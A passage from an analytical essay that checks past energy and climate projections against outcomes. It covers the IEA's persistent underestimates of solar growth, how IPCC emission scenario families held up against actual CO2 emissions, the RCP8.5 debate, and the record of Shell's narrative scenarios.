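Two facts suggest that bias was not the main cause of the solar error. First, Creutzig found that Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010, the most optimistic in his comparison, were also too low. They assumed that solar growth would slow to between 24% and 32% a year. Second, a general bias against renewables should have affected wind about as much as solar and made the projections for concentrating solar too low, but neither happened. Bias may still have played a part, especially in the projections for carbon capture, but the error for solar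 panels needs a separate explanation.

### Constant additions against exponential growth

The most important cause is how many panels the IEA assumed the world would install each year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by his colleague Auke Hoekstra. The chart shows that each edition's central scenario starts from a higher level of annual installations than the last, but then keeps them close to that level for decades.

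The central scenario in the IEA's 2015 outlook projected average additions of 34 GW of solar and 40 GW of wind a year, according to *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (Breyer, 2015). The world had just installed 51 GW of wind in one year and was about to install at least 50 GW of solar. Breyer described the scenario as projecting a collapse of both markets.

His comparison is a little unfair, because the 34 GW is probably the net increase after old panels retire. Replacing all 180 GW of existing panels by 2040, when the edition's projections end, would require another 7 GW a year. That would bring the total to about 41 GW a year, still below the 2015 level. For wind, replacing the roughly 350 GW of existing turbines would raise the total to about 53 GW a year. The IEA therefore projected a shrinking solar market but a roughly flat one for wind.

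The table shows how quickly constant additions fall behind steady percentage growth. Each column starts from the 180 GW installed by the end of 2014. The second column raises the IEA's additions by half, as a side case might. The last column uses the steady growth rate that leads to the actual 1,610 GW in 2023.

| End of year | 34 GW added a year | 51 GW added a year | Growth of 27.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
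| 2014 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2017 | 282 | 333 | 370 |
| 2020 | 384 | 486 | 780 |
| 2023 | 486 | 639 | 1,610 |

Adding 34 GW a year to 180 GW gives growth of 19% in the first year but only 7.5% in the ninth. Constant additions therefore imply that percentage growth slows sharply from the start. Raising the additions by half makes little difference, so a range built around constant additions can miss the outcome by a factor of several.

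Updating the starting point each year doesn't solve the problem either. An edition written at the end of 2017 would have started from about 370 GW. With additions constant at 80 GW a year, its projection would have reached 850 GW in 2023, about half the actual amount.

Evans and Viisainen compare the 2023 total with 1,405 GW, the capacity they say the IEA's 2015 edition projected for 2050. The world passed that level 27 years early. The 2015 edition stopped at 2040, so they probably extended its trend. Adding a constant 34 GW a year to 180 GW for 36 years gives 1,404 GW, 1 GW below their figure.

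Projecting constant annual additions led to smaller errors for wind than for solar because wind installations grew more gradually. In the 2010 New Policies Scenario, wind capacity rises by 32 to 35 GW a year in every period up to 2035. Actual additions averaged 51 GW a year from 2008 to 2020, about 50% more. Solar additions in the same scenario averaged 8 GW a year up to 2020, while actual additions averaged 58 GW.

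Extending the exponential trend would also have been unreliable. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and extrapolates this to 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar still supplied only a few percent in the mid-2020s. From 180 GW at the end of 2014, growth of 42.5% a year would have led to about 6,200 GW ten years later, 2.8 times the actual figure of around 2,200 GW. Adding 34 GW a year would have given 520 GW, too low by a factor of 4.2. A range between the two projections would have contained the outcome, but it would have been very wide.

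### Costs, growth limits and late additions

Flat installations are hard to reconcile with falling costs. Creutzig reports that the cost of solar panels fell by about 23% each time installed capacity doubled. In the New Policies Scenario of 2010, capacity doubles almost three times by 2020, which would cut costs by a little over half. Capacity actually doubled about five and a half times, enough to cut costs by 77%. A model that underestimates installations also underestimates cost reductions, and the high projected costs in turn lower its projected installations.

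Koomey found the same inconsistency in the 2017 and 2018 editions, where projected annual solar installations stayed around 100 GW for two decades. Starting from roughly 500 GW in 2018, that would bring capacity to 2,500 GW and cut costs by 40% to 50%, which would normally lead people to install more panels each year.

He suspects that the IEA's model limits the share of electricity that can come from solar and wind, because grid operators must balance a supply that varies with the weather. He did not have access to the model, but he had helped find such limits in NEMS, the model that EIA uses for American projections. Those limits held back wind power even when he and his colleagues added a high carbon tax. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that professional forecasts, including the IEA's, generally assumed that variability and storage problems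 would slow solar growth.

Those problems are real, but batteries also became cheaper and more common than the IEA expected. In its 2022 edition, the IEA projected 1,296 GW of battery storage in 2050. Two years later it projected 1,630 GW in 2030, as Evans and Viisainen report. Lopez and colleagues add that the IEA's model seems to include only large grid batteries, not those in homes and cars. With less storage, a model can fit less solar power into the grid.

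The IEA also added some technologies to its outlooks late. The University of Technology Sydney notes that offshore wind was missing from them until it was already supplying a significant amount of electricity. If no scenario includes a technology, the projected range for it is zero, so any growth falls outside that range.

### The defense that these are not forecasts

The IEA's 2024 outlook states that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". The IEA designs them to show decision-makers the effects of their options, not to predict which they will choose. On this view, solar exceeded the projections because governments adopted stronger policies than the scenarios assumed.

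Creutzig attributes much of the early growth to two policy changes, Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power and California's renewable energy quotas. An outlook that assumes unchanged policies can't be expected to include such measures before governments announce them.

The IEA must have been wrong about the technology as well as about governments, because even its scenarios with much stronger policies did not come close to actual deployment. The 450 Scenario assumed a worldwide effort to limit warming, yet it had only 37% more solar capacity in 2020 than Current Policies. Koomey found that in the 2017 and 2018 editions, annual installations by 2040 were roughly twice as high in the most ambitious scenario as in the central one. The actual error was much larger than either difference.

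The IEA could reasonably reply that a normative scenario is not an upper limit for solar. The 450 Scenario spreads its emission cuts across nuclear power, carbon capture, efficiency and other options, and governments can do less than it requires overall while doing more for solar. That also means none of the published scenarios had very strong solar growth, even though solar was already the fastest-growing source.

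Lopez and colleagues found that the IEA's most ambitious climate scenario, the 2022 edition of Net Zero, had the highest solar capacity of any scenario up to that year, at 15.5 terawatts (TW, or thousand GW) in 2050. By 2024, the IEA projected over 16 TW in 2050 under stated policies alone, which is its estimate of where existing policies are heading.

The defense doesn't apply at all to the IEA's *Renewables* reports, which it publishes every year as forecasts for about five years ahead. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, compared three of them for the years 2022 to 2026:

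- the 2020 report forecast 1,092 GW of new renewable capacity;
- the 2021 report forecast 1,496 GW;
- the 2022 report forecast 1,920 GW.

The IEA attributed the last increase mainly to high fuel prices and new policies after Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither can explain the earlier 37% increase, which came before the invasion.

Even the highest of these forecasts was too low. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* projects 4,770 GW of additions for 2026 to 2031, 57% more than in 2020 to 2025, which implies about 3,040 GW in the earlier period. Subtracting roughly 600 GW for 2020 and 2021 leaves about 2,400 GW for the four years from 2022 to 2025, a quarter more than the 2022 report had forecast for five years.

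### Installations in 2025 and 2026

Growth in annual solar installations has slowed sharply. The world installed 593 GW in 2024, according to Lopez and colleagues, and in October 2025 the IEA expected nearly 600 GW for 2025. The IEA also cut its forecast for all renewables in 2025 to 2030 by 5%, mostly because of solar, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports. China had replaced fixed prices for new solar and wind projects with auctions, which made revenues less certain. The IEA said this change was "lowering growth expectations", according to Argus Media.

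The IEA lowered its expectations for China again in November 2026. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) also reports a 55% fall in Chinese solar installations. Part of the fall is probably temporary, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the auctions began. But China accounts for 53% of the renewable capacity the IEA expects the world to add by 2031, so a long slump there would lower the global total considerably.

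The IEA forecasts 3.6 TW of new solar capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Its forecast a year earlier was also 3.6 TW, for 2025 to 2030. Both average 600 GW a year, about the level of 2025, so the IEA is again projecting constant additions. This time recent data support the projection, although two or three flat years are not much evidence after decades of rapid growth.

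A slowdown would also challenge the forecasts of the IEA's critics. Lopez and colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and possibly 3,000 GW in the 2030s. They also pointed out that installations in the IEA's 2022 Net Zero scenario peak at 657 GW a year, and only in 2040. Actual installations came within 10% of that peak in 2024 but have not yet clearly passed it.

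The 2025 *World Energy Outlook* brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which the IEA had last published in 2019. pv magazine reports that annual solar additions in this scenario stay near their 2024 level, averaging 540 GW up to 2035, mainly because grids struggle to absorb more solar power. In the Stated Policies Scenario, solar energy use grows by 344% by 2035, according to *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025).

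These figures imply that, in the new exploratory scenarios, solar capacity would grow from about 2.2 TW at the end of 2024 to roughly 8.1 TW in 2035 under Current Policies, or roughly 9.8 TW under Stated Policies if capacity grows in proportion to use. The higher estimate is only about 20% above the lower one. If additions fell to 400 GW a year from 2026, capacity would reach 6.8 TW in 2035. If they grew by 10% a year from the 2025 level, it would reach 13.3 TW. Capacity could therefore end up below or above the scenario range without growth that is unusual by solar's past standards.

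## Global carbon dioxide emissions against the climate scenario families

The IEA's solar projections were several times too low, but climate researchers have done much better with total carbon dioxide emissions. Until at least 2018, actual emissions stayed within the range of every family of climate scenarios published since 1992. Several components of the total fell outside their ranges, and researchers have argued for twenty years about whether the ranges are too low or too high.

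### The families

Climate models need emissions figures up to 2100. Researchers produce scenarios of these emissions with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and land use. The IPCC has commissioned or encouraged several families of these scenarios since 1990. The table draws on Pedersen and colleagues and on Cointe's *Scenarios*, a history of how the IPCC came to rely on scenarios.

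| Family | Year | Scenarios | What varied | Climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | 4 | Energy mix, efficiency, strength of policy | In two of the four |
| IS92 | 1992 | 6 | Population, income, fossil fuel resources | None beyond existing measures |
| SRES | 2000 | 40, with six as markers | Global or regional outlook, economic or environmental priorities | None beyond existing measures |
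| RCP | 2011 | 4 | Human influence on the climate in 2100 | In the lower pathways |
| SSP | 2017 | 5 baselines, plus versions with policy | Population, economic growth, inequality, technology | Only in the added versions |

SA90, named after the IPCC's 1990 *Scientific Assessment*, had one baseline, one low-emissions scenario and two scenarios in which governments limit emissions. The IPCC then told the developers of IS92 and SRES to leave new climate policy out. In those families, low emissions therefore result from other causes, such as slower population growth or faster progress in clean technology.

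For the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), researchers picked four published scenarios by their radiative forcing in 2100. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that human activity traps in the climate system, measured in watts per square meter, and RCP8.5 reaches 8.5. The four scenarios came from different models with different economic assumptions, so an evaluator can test their emissions, but they share no explanation of what drives those emissions. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) provide a common explanation through five storylines. Each storyline has a baseline without climate policy, and modelers add policies, usually a carbon price, to reach lower forcing.

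### The world total

Pedersen and colleagues compared the scenario families with actual emissions from fossil fuels and industry, which grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018. Emissions stayed well inside the IS92, SRES and SSP baseline ranges. They rose above the SA90 range after 2000, but only slightly. Emissions in SA90's highest scenario grow by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, while actual emissions grew by 1.8%. The later families added scenarios with unusually high emissions, which SA90 lacked.

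The IPCC made a similar comparison in its sixth assessment report, but its chart starts with IS92 and so leaves out the only scenario family whose range did not include actual emissions.

Three hits out of four is a good result, but weaker than it looks. All four tests use the same emissions record, so they are far from independent. The range of five or six random draws from the right distribution would also contain the outcome about 70% of the time. The SSP test also involves little foresight, because the baselines start in 2005 but their developers worked on them until 2016, so they could have known most of the emissions up to 2018 before they finished.

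IS92 provides the best evidence. Its developers used a single model from the US Environmental Protection Agency and had few earlier studies to learn from, yet actual emissions stayed within their range for more than 25 years. Two of Pedersen's co-authors, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, helped develop some of the scenarios they were evaluating, but their result for total emissions is easy to check, and they also report the misses.

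### The parts of the total

The table shows where actual growth fell relative to each family's range, according to Pedersen and colleagues. The comparisons start in 1990 for IS92 and SRES and in 2005 for the SSP baselines.

| Growth in | IS92 | SRES | SSP baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| World emissions | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Emissions outside the OECD | Above | Above | Inside, near the top |
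| Emissions in the OECD | Inside, near the bottom | Below | Below |
| Non-fossil energy | Below | At the bottom edge | Inside |
| World population | Inside | Inside | Above |
| World GDP | Inside | Inside | Below |

Total emissions fell within the ranges of all three families, but only about half of the other fifteen entries fell within theirs. We would expect about ten of fifteen random draws to do so. Because the entries are not independent, they can't prove that the ranges were too narrow, but they do show that the scenarios look better when judged on total emissions alone.

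The scenarios underestimated growth most notably in China and India, which may be partly because manufacturing moved between regions. When a factory relocates from Ohio to Guangdong, emissions fall in one region and rise in the other, while the total changes much less. The scenario developers explicitly modeled trade only in energy.

Pedersen and colleagues calculate that emissions from the goods and services people consume exceed emissions within the country by 1.3 tonnes per person in the United States and 1.4 in the European Union. Multiplying by population gives a total of about 1.1 billion tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide a year. World emissions rose by about 14 Gt between 1990 and 2018, so trade with these two economies can explain only a small part of the growth elsewhere. That trade could still have been enough to push OECD emissions below their scenario range. Pedersen and colleagues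 did not identify the main reason they fell below it.

In the IS92 scenarios, energy from nuclear, hydroelectric and other non-fossil sources grows by 2.8% to 4.9% a year. From 1990 to 2017 it grew by 1.7% a year, no faster than fossil energy. It rose by 58% over that period, whereas growth of 2.8% a year would have more than doubled it. Nuclear power fell short of most scenarios, and solar power, though it exceeded the IEA's projections, was still too small to make up the difference.

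The effect on emissions was limited because non-fossil sources supplied only about 18% of the world's energy. With the same total energy use, fossil fuel use in 2017 would have been about 7% lower if non-fossil sources had grown by 2.8% a year, and almost 30% lower if they had grown by 4.9% a year.

Accounting conventions make this comparison less certain. The IS92 figure for hydroelectric power in 1990 is three times the one in IEA statistics. Pedersen and colleagues did not adjust the older families' energy data because they couldn't be sure what the developers had assumed. A different convention would change each source's weight in the non-fossil total, and therefore the total's growth rate.

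The scenarios missed most completely on emission intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of GDP. *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections* reports that intensity rose by 0.37% a year in the 2000s, while every main IS92 and SRES scenario projected a fall of between 0.1% and 1.75% a year. The scenarios appear to match the record on a chart of levels only because their starting values were wrong.

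**Population and GDP.** Pedersen and colleagues write twice that actual population growth was above the range of the SSP baselines and once that it was below. "Above" is almost certainly right, because they also found that growth was mid-range outside the OECD and near the top within it, which doesn't fit a world total below the range. The developers have since revised the SSPs in the same direction. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the updated versions have larger populations, and incomes per person in 2100 that are 10% to 25% lower.

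The paper consistently reports that world GDP growth from 2005 was below the SSP range, but its regional results are inconsistent. The results section reports growth below the range outside the OECD and above the range inside it, while the conclusion reports the reverse. Either pattern could produce the global shortfall, so the world figure can't show which is correct, and the regional GDP results are best ignored.

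### Too high, too low, too high again

Emissions growth averaged 0.6% a year from 1992 to 1998, 2.6% from 1999 to 2012 and 0.8% from 2013 to 2018. The fast and slow periods offset each other, which is another reason the long-term total stayed near the middle of the ranges. Critics tended to call the scenarios too high after a slow period and too low during a fast one.

In 2003 Ian Castles and David Henderson argued that SRES overstated future emissions because its modelers had compared countries' incomes at market exchange rates. These rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because prices there are lower. Closing this exaggerated income gap in a scenario would require faster economic growth, which would also make emissions grow faster. Later research found that the choice of exchange rate made little difference to emissions. Emissions outside the OECD grew faster than in the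 SRES scenarios, although the critics had expected them to grow more slowly.

Raupach and colleagues warned in 2007 that emissions were outrunning SRES, after growth of about 3.3% a year since 2000. But the full set of 40 SRES scenarios included growth of up to 3.95% a year in the decade to 2010, according to a blog post, *misrepresentation of ipcc co2 emission* (2010). The post gives the full range for 2010 emissions, equivalent to 27 to 38 Gt of carbon dioxide. Actual emissions were a little over 33 Gt, slightly above the middle of that range, based on the chart in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026).

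Manning, van Vuuren and colleagues added in their 2010 reply that the recession had brought emissions back toward the middle of the range. The next figures supported their warning about short periods. Skeptical Science's *IEA CO2 Emissions Update 2010* reports that energy emissions grew faster than in the IPCC's worst case between 2003 and 2008, fell from 29.4 to 29.0 Gt in 2009, then rose to 30.6 Gt in 2010, the largest annual increase on record.

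Raupach and colleagues were wrong if they meant that emissions would leave the scenario range, but they had noticed a real change. They attributed the fast growth in emissions to a reversal of the earlier decline in energy intensity, and the rise in emissions per dollar during the 2000s is one of the clearest misses in the scenario record.

After 2012 emissions growth slowed, and the criticism changed direction again. Burgess and colleagues argued in 2020 that the IPCC's baseline scenarios had overestimated both emissions and economic growth since 2005, mostly because income per person had grown more slowly than the scenarios assumed. Pedersen and colleagues found no systematic overestimate across the families. The two findings are compatible, because an outcome can fall within a range even when most of the scenarios in it are too high. Pedersen and colleagues also report that world GDP growth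 was below the SSP range and that emissions growth from 2010 to 2018 was at the low end of the range.

### RCP8.5

The sharpest dispute concerns RCP8.5, a scenario with fast-growing emissions and a large expansion of coal. Researchers chose it as a high case, close to the 90th percentile of the scenarios published at the time, but many later studies used it as "business as usual", the expected result of doing nothing about climate change. Researchers had treated IS92a similarly in the 1990s. Cointe notes that they often used it alone as a baseline, despite explicit advice to use all six IS92 scenarios.

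RCP8.5's growth in coal power was less unusual when modelers were developing the scenario. The Honest Broker points out that the IEA's outlooks from 2006 to 2008 also projected a massive increase. The IEA had cut those projections substantially by 2010, a year before RCP8.5 appeared in a journal. The RCPs took years to develop, and climate modelers then needed more years to use them, so an assumption could be outdated before most readers saw the results.

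Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters warned in 2020 against treating RCP8.5 as business as usual, because its assumptions about coal had become implausible. But Schwalm and colleagues recommended the scenario that same year for planning up to mid-century. They found that cumulative emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within about 1%, and no other RCP came as close. Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions were already diverging from it.

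Cumulative emissions matter most for warming, so Schwalm and colleagues had good reason to use them, but a cumulative total responds slowly to a change in trend. If emissions start at 30 Gt a year and grow for fifteen years at 2.5% rather than 1% a year, annual emissions end up 25% higher but cumulative emissions only 13% higher. The period since 2005 also began with seven or eight years of rapid growth, which would have made almost any high scenario look accurate.

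Data on annual emissions now clearly support Hausfather and Peters. Interpolating between RCP8.5's values for 2020 and 2030 gives about 47 Gt of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2026, almost a quarter more than the actual figure of about 38 Gt.

### Emissions in 2026 and the new range

The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (November 2026) projects 38.2 Gt of emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, and attributes the decline largely to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 Gt.

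The table compares fossil and industrial carbon dioxide emissions, in Gt, with the six SRES markers. The marker values for 2026 are interpolated between those for 2020 and 2030.

| | Lowest marker | Highest marker | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 29 | 35 | 33 |
| 2026 | 36 | 49 | 38 |

Emissions have moved from the upper half of the SRES range to its lowest quarter. They were at the low end of the SSP baselines in 2018 and have grown by only about 0.5% a year since, so they have probably reached the bottom of that range or dropped below it. Neither family's baselines include new climate policy, whereas actual emissions reflect subsidies for renewables, carbon prices and other measures. Policies that the scenarios left out on purpose would therefore partly explain a drop below the range.

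The regional pattern has continued this year, with emissions falling by 1.3% in the United States and 1.5% in the European Union, and rising by 4.4% in India. China's 0.9% fall matters most because China produces 32% of the world total.

Climate modelers have adopted a new family of scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios, from "High" to "Very Low". None is a baseline without climate policy. The Medium scenario keeps the policies of 2025, and High assumes that governments abandon many of them.

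Hausfather puts warming in 2100 at 1.6°C to 3.3°C under the new scenarios, a range narrower at both ends than the 1.5°C to 4.7°C of the SSP scenarios. The highest scenario in each of the three previous generations reached 4.6°C to 4.9°C. These are central estimates, and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the modelers' association IAMC, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

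Van Vuuren and colleagues now call the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Several of them helped to develop the earlier scenario families, which makes the concession more convincing. They don't give probabilities for the new scenarios, and they acknowledge that plausibility is subjective and that emissions could end up outside the new scenarios' range.

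The top of the new range implies slow growth by past standards. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect annual emissions in 2100 to be at most about a third higher than today, or average growth of 0.4% a year. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including land use, grew by 0.3% a year in the last decade but by 1.7% in the decade before. If growth returned to 1.7%, emissions would be a third higher than today in about 17 years.

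There are good reasons to think fast emissions growth won't return. Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions growth that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, and these technologies are unlikely to become expensive again. Still, views about the top of the scenario range have shifted along with recent emissions growth. In 2013, after a decade of fast growth, some researchers were asking whether the top of the RCP range was too low. Modelers have since lowered the top of the range, after a decade of slow growth.

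Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, would narrow the range further. He keeps only scenarios that agree with recent emissions and near-term projections, and finds none with central warming above 3°C, which would exclude the new High scenario. His method has the same weakness, because in 2010 a filter based on recent growth would have favored the highest scenarios.

### Why twenty years barely test a range for 2100

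Scenarios that differ widely in 2100 are almost identical at first, because power stations, buildings and vehicles last for decades. Two paths that start together and grow by 0.5% and 1.5% a year are 5% apart after five years and 22% apart after twenty, but after a century one is 2.7 times the other. The pandemic reduced emissions by 5.7% in 2020, so shocks can hide the difference between scenarios for years. Data revisions can hide it too. This year's Global Carbon Budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year, nearly 1%.

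Emissions scenarios diverge slowly at first. In 2010 the highest of the 40 SRES scenarios was only 1.4 times the lowest. By 2100, annual emissions range from about 11 Gt to almost 130 Gt, a factor of more than ten, across the scenarios that Pedersen and colleagues group by storyline. Those groups leave out the RCPs and the SSP versions with policy. An outcome inside the narrow early part of the range shows that the modelers got the starting point and the first years about right, but it is hardly evidence about the later years.

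The order of the scenarios also changes over time. In 2026, emissions are about 39 Gt in SRES B1, a scenario of global cooperation on sustainability, and about 36 Gt in B2, its more regional counterpart. By 2100 B2 is higher, because its emissions keep rising while those in B1 peak and then fall below today's level. Actual emissions are now between the two, but this doesn't show which of the two the world is following.

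A projection can also be right for the wrong reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge. The errors in IS92 offset each other up to 2018, but they may not continue to. Most future growth in emissions will probably come from countries outside the OECD, where the older scenarios were too low.

The new family will take even longer to test. Its modelers matched all seven scenarios to actual emissions in 2023 and expect little difference between them before 2030. The High-to-Low scenario roughly follows High until the middle of the century and then drops to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100, so emissions data from before about 2050 can't be used to distinguish the two.

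## Shell's scenarios and other narrative energy scenarios

Each SRES scenario came with a storyline about politics, technology and the economy. Ged Davis, one of the lead authors, was from Shell, the oil company that had made such stories popular among planners. Narrative scenarios start with a story and add numbers later or not at all, which makes Shell's scenarios hard to score. Their reputation rests largely on one event, the oil crisis of 1973.

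Two histories cover Shell's early scenario work. Jefferson (2022), who wrote *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and still owns the scenario booklets of that decade. Andersson (2020), a historian from outside the company, used the planners' papers in Oxford for *Ghost in a Shell*. Neither calculates how often outcomes fell inside the scenarios.

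### How Shell builds a set

In the 1960s Shell's planners used a computer model to make five-year forecasts, which showed steady expansion. In 1967 two planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, where Herman Kahn had large companies imagine several different futures up to the year 2000. Wack became the best-known advocate of this method.

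1. The planners ask managers across the company what they expect and what worries them.
2. They separate "predetermined elements", developments already under way that should continue in any future, from the uncertainties.
3. They write two or three stories that share the predetermined elements but resolve the main uncertainties differently.
4. They use Shell's World Energy Model to turn each story into figures, and to check that no technology grows faster than industry could build it.
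5. Managers test their plans against every story in workshops.

The energy model has supported the scenarios only since 2008. An earlier model, attempted in 1974, had over 3,000 equations, took almost twenty hours to run and won little support.

Recent Shell scenarios include Sky 2050, which works backward from limiting warming to 1.5°C, and Surge, in which artificial intelligence speeds up growth. Shell says that none of its scenarios are predictions. They have also had less influence on spending than their fame suggests. Writing from inside the company, Cornelius, Romani and Van De Putte (2004) concluded in *Three decades of scenario planning in Shell* that Shell did not fully use scenarios for investment decisions.

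### Before and after the 1973 embargo

In the 1967 exercise, Shell's planners described two possible worlds. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, developing countries stayed powerless and multinational companies dominated world trade. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", oil-producing countries restricted supply, Western governments responded with regulation, and the big oil companies declined. The planners had therefore identified producer power as a major uncertainty six years before the embargo. Andersson reports that a BP study also foresaw OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, limiting supply.

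The oil prices in Shell's early scenarios were much too low. In January 1971 the planners could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later they expected sudden changes in price and supply before 1980, but even their highest scenario, "Energy Crisis", had oil at $6.15. Oil cost about $11 in 1974 and 1975, four times the first figure and almost twice the second. In May 1973, five months before the embargo, the planners issued a separate paper warning of a threat to the industrialized world, which they called "an extreme assumption".

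The claim that Shell foresaw the price rise comes mainly from later accounts. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that the "Rapids" scenarios of 1972 had anticipated it. Andersson dates the start of work on those scenarios to 1971, but she cites Wack's article and a Shell review from 1976. According to Jefferson, the planners introduced the term "Rapids" in a booklet of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Documents from the time support a narrower claim, that Shell's planners correctly anticipated the cause and direction of the price change but not its size.

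Shell (2013) says the scenarios gained the company billions of dollars in the 1970s, because it sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. Jefferson's account partly supports this, since he remembers the planners mostly discouraging heavy investment, including in refining and chemicals. But the early scenarios also encouraged Shell to invest in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 it paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor company, and it gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably. Any estimate of the gains from the scenarios should subtract such losses.

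The planners also handled the next two oil shocks poorly. Jefferson says he suspected in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one colleague agreed. The June 1978 booklet did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, months before the revolution. Jefferson also faults Wack and Newland for preparing too late for the price collapse of the mid-1980s. He isn't neutral, since he believes he won the argument, but he reports these failures in a review that otherwise defends Shell's work.

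### The few figures that can be scored

Shell's public booklets and the two histories contain few numbers whose target year has passed. The table lists four of them, with rounded outcomes.

| Scenario set | Quantity | Scenario values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Oil price in 1975 | At most $2.75 | $11 |
| January 1973 | Oil price in the crisis | At most $6.15 | $11 in 1974 |
| October 1974 | Non-fossil share of electricity in 1980 | 42% and 45% | 30% |
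| 2005 | World economic growth to 2025, per year | 2.6%, 3.1% and 3.8% | 2.8% to 3.4% |

Only the last outcome fell inside the range. The scenarios' growth rates come from Snowdon (2005), in *Shell Global Scenarios to 2025*. Actual growth was about 2.8% a year at market exchange rates and 3.4% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Both figures are inside the range, despite a financial crisis and a pandemic. This is a good result over twenty years, although the range of three random draws would also have contained the outcome half the time.

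One hit in four is weak evidence about how accurate Shell is in general. The two oil price misses have the same cause, and Jefferson may have quoted the early prices because they were so wrong.

In Shell's 2001 scenario "Dynamics as Usual", wind and solar power grow by about 20% a year for two decades, which multiplies capacity by 38. The world had roughly 17 GW of wind and 1 GW of solar panels in 2000, so that growth would have led to about 650 GW of wind and 40 GW of solar in 2020. The actual figures were about 730 GW of wind and 710 GW of solar. Like the IEA, Shell's planners were nearly right on wind and far too low on solar. They expected solar panels to win only niche markets after 2020 until a new generation of technology arrived.

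Other scenario writers overestimated renewables as a whole. A 1994 World Energy Council study that Jefferson helped edit included an "Ecologically Driven" case in which renewables supplied up to 29.6% of the world's energy in 2020. The actual share was about 15% to 20%, depending on how statisticians convert electricity into primary energy.

### Three sets that ran to 2020

Shell's archive lists global scenario sets from 1992, 1995 and 1998 that all end in 2020. The 1992 set had two scenarios. "New Frontiers" described open markets and fast growth, while "Barricades" described a divided world with restricted trade. In New Frontiers, solar panels and other renewables produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places by 2020. That was right, although solar power was very expensive in 1992.

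Shell abandoned Barricades three years later. Climate Files' *1995 Shell Global Scenarios 1995-2020* quotes the planners as calling globalization, liberalization and technology "pre-determined" forces, which they together named TINA, for "There Is No Alternative". Both 1995 scenarios explored how to benefit from TINA, and Shell (1998) called Barricades "an unsustainable world". But by 2020, the United States and China had imposed tariffs on much of their trade with each other, and Britain had left the European Union. The planners had dropped the scenario that best described these events because they had come to treat an uncertainty as predetermined.

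The 1998 set again had two scenarios. In "The New Game", international institutions solve global problems, while in "People Power", wealthier and better educated individuals overwhelm those institutions. The public booklet, Shell's *Global Scenarios 1998-2020* (1999), has too few figures for a coverage test, but it describes several events precisely enough to check.

| Event | Scenario | What happened by 2020 |
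|---|---|---|
| The EU ratifies the Kyoto climate agreement and the US does not | People Power | Correct |
| A bubble bursts, causing the worst recession since the 1930s | People Power | Shares crashed in 2000, but that recession came in 2008 |
| The world economy grows by 5% a year from 2015 to 2020 | People Power | About 3% a year even before the pandemic |
| Climate policy drives coal out of the OECD energy mix | The New Game | Coal still supplied about a fifth of OECD electricity |
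| Middle Eastern producers keep oil cheap on purpose | The New Game | Only for about two years from late 2014 |
| Sought-after new cars are three times as fuel-efficient | The New Game | Only electric cars, about 4% of sales |
| A World Environment Organisation oversees emissions trading | The New Game | No such body exists |

People Power did better, but some of what it got right was easy to predict. The two scenarios made opposite assumptions about whether the Kyoto agreement would work, so one of them was almost certain to look right. People Power also had "volatile" oil prices, which describes nearly any twenty-year period. The growth figures were easier to prove wrong. In The New Game, economic growth averages just under 4% a year over the whole period. Actual growth to 2020 was about 2.8% a year at market exchange rates and 3.5% at purchasing power parity.

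Readers can also remember the vivid successes and forget the failures. In the internal version of People Power, storms devastate the American east coast in 2010, and environmental groups then sue the government and fossil fuel companies. Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, and such lawsuits multiplied later in the decade. The same set of scenarios also included a global lender of last resort from 2006 and a "G9" with China and India as members, neither of which happened.

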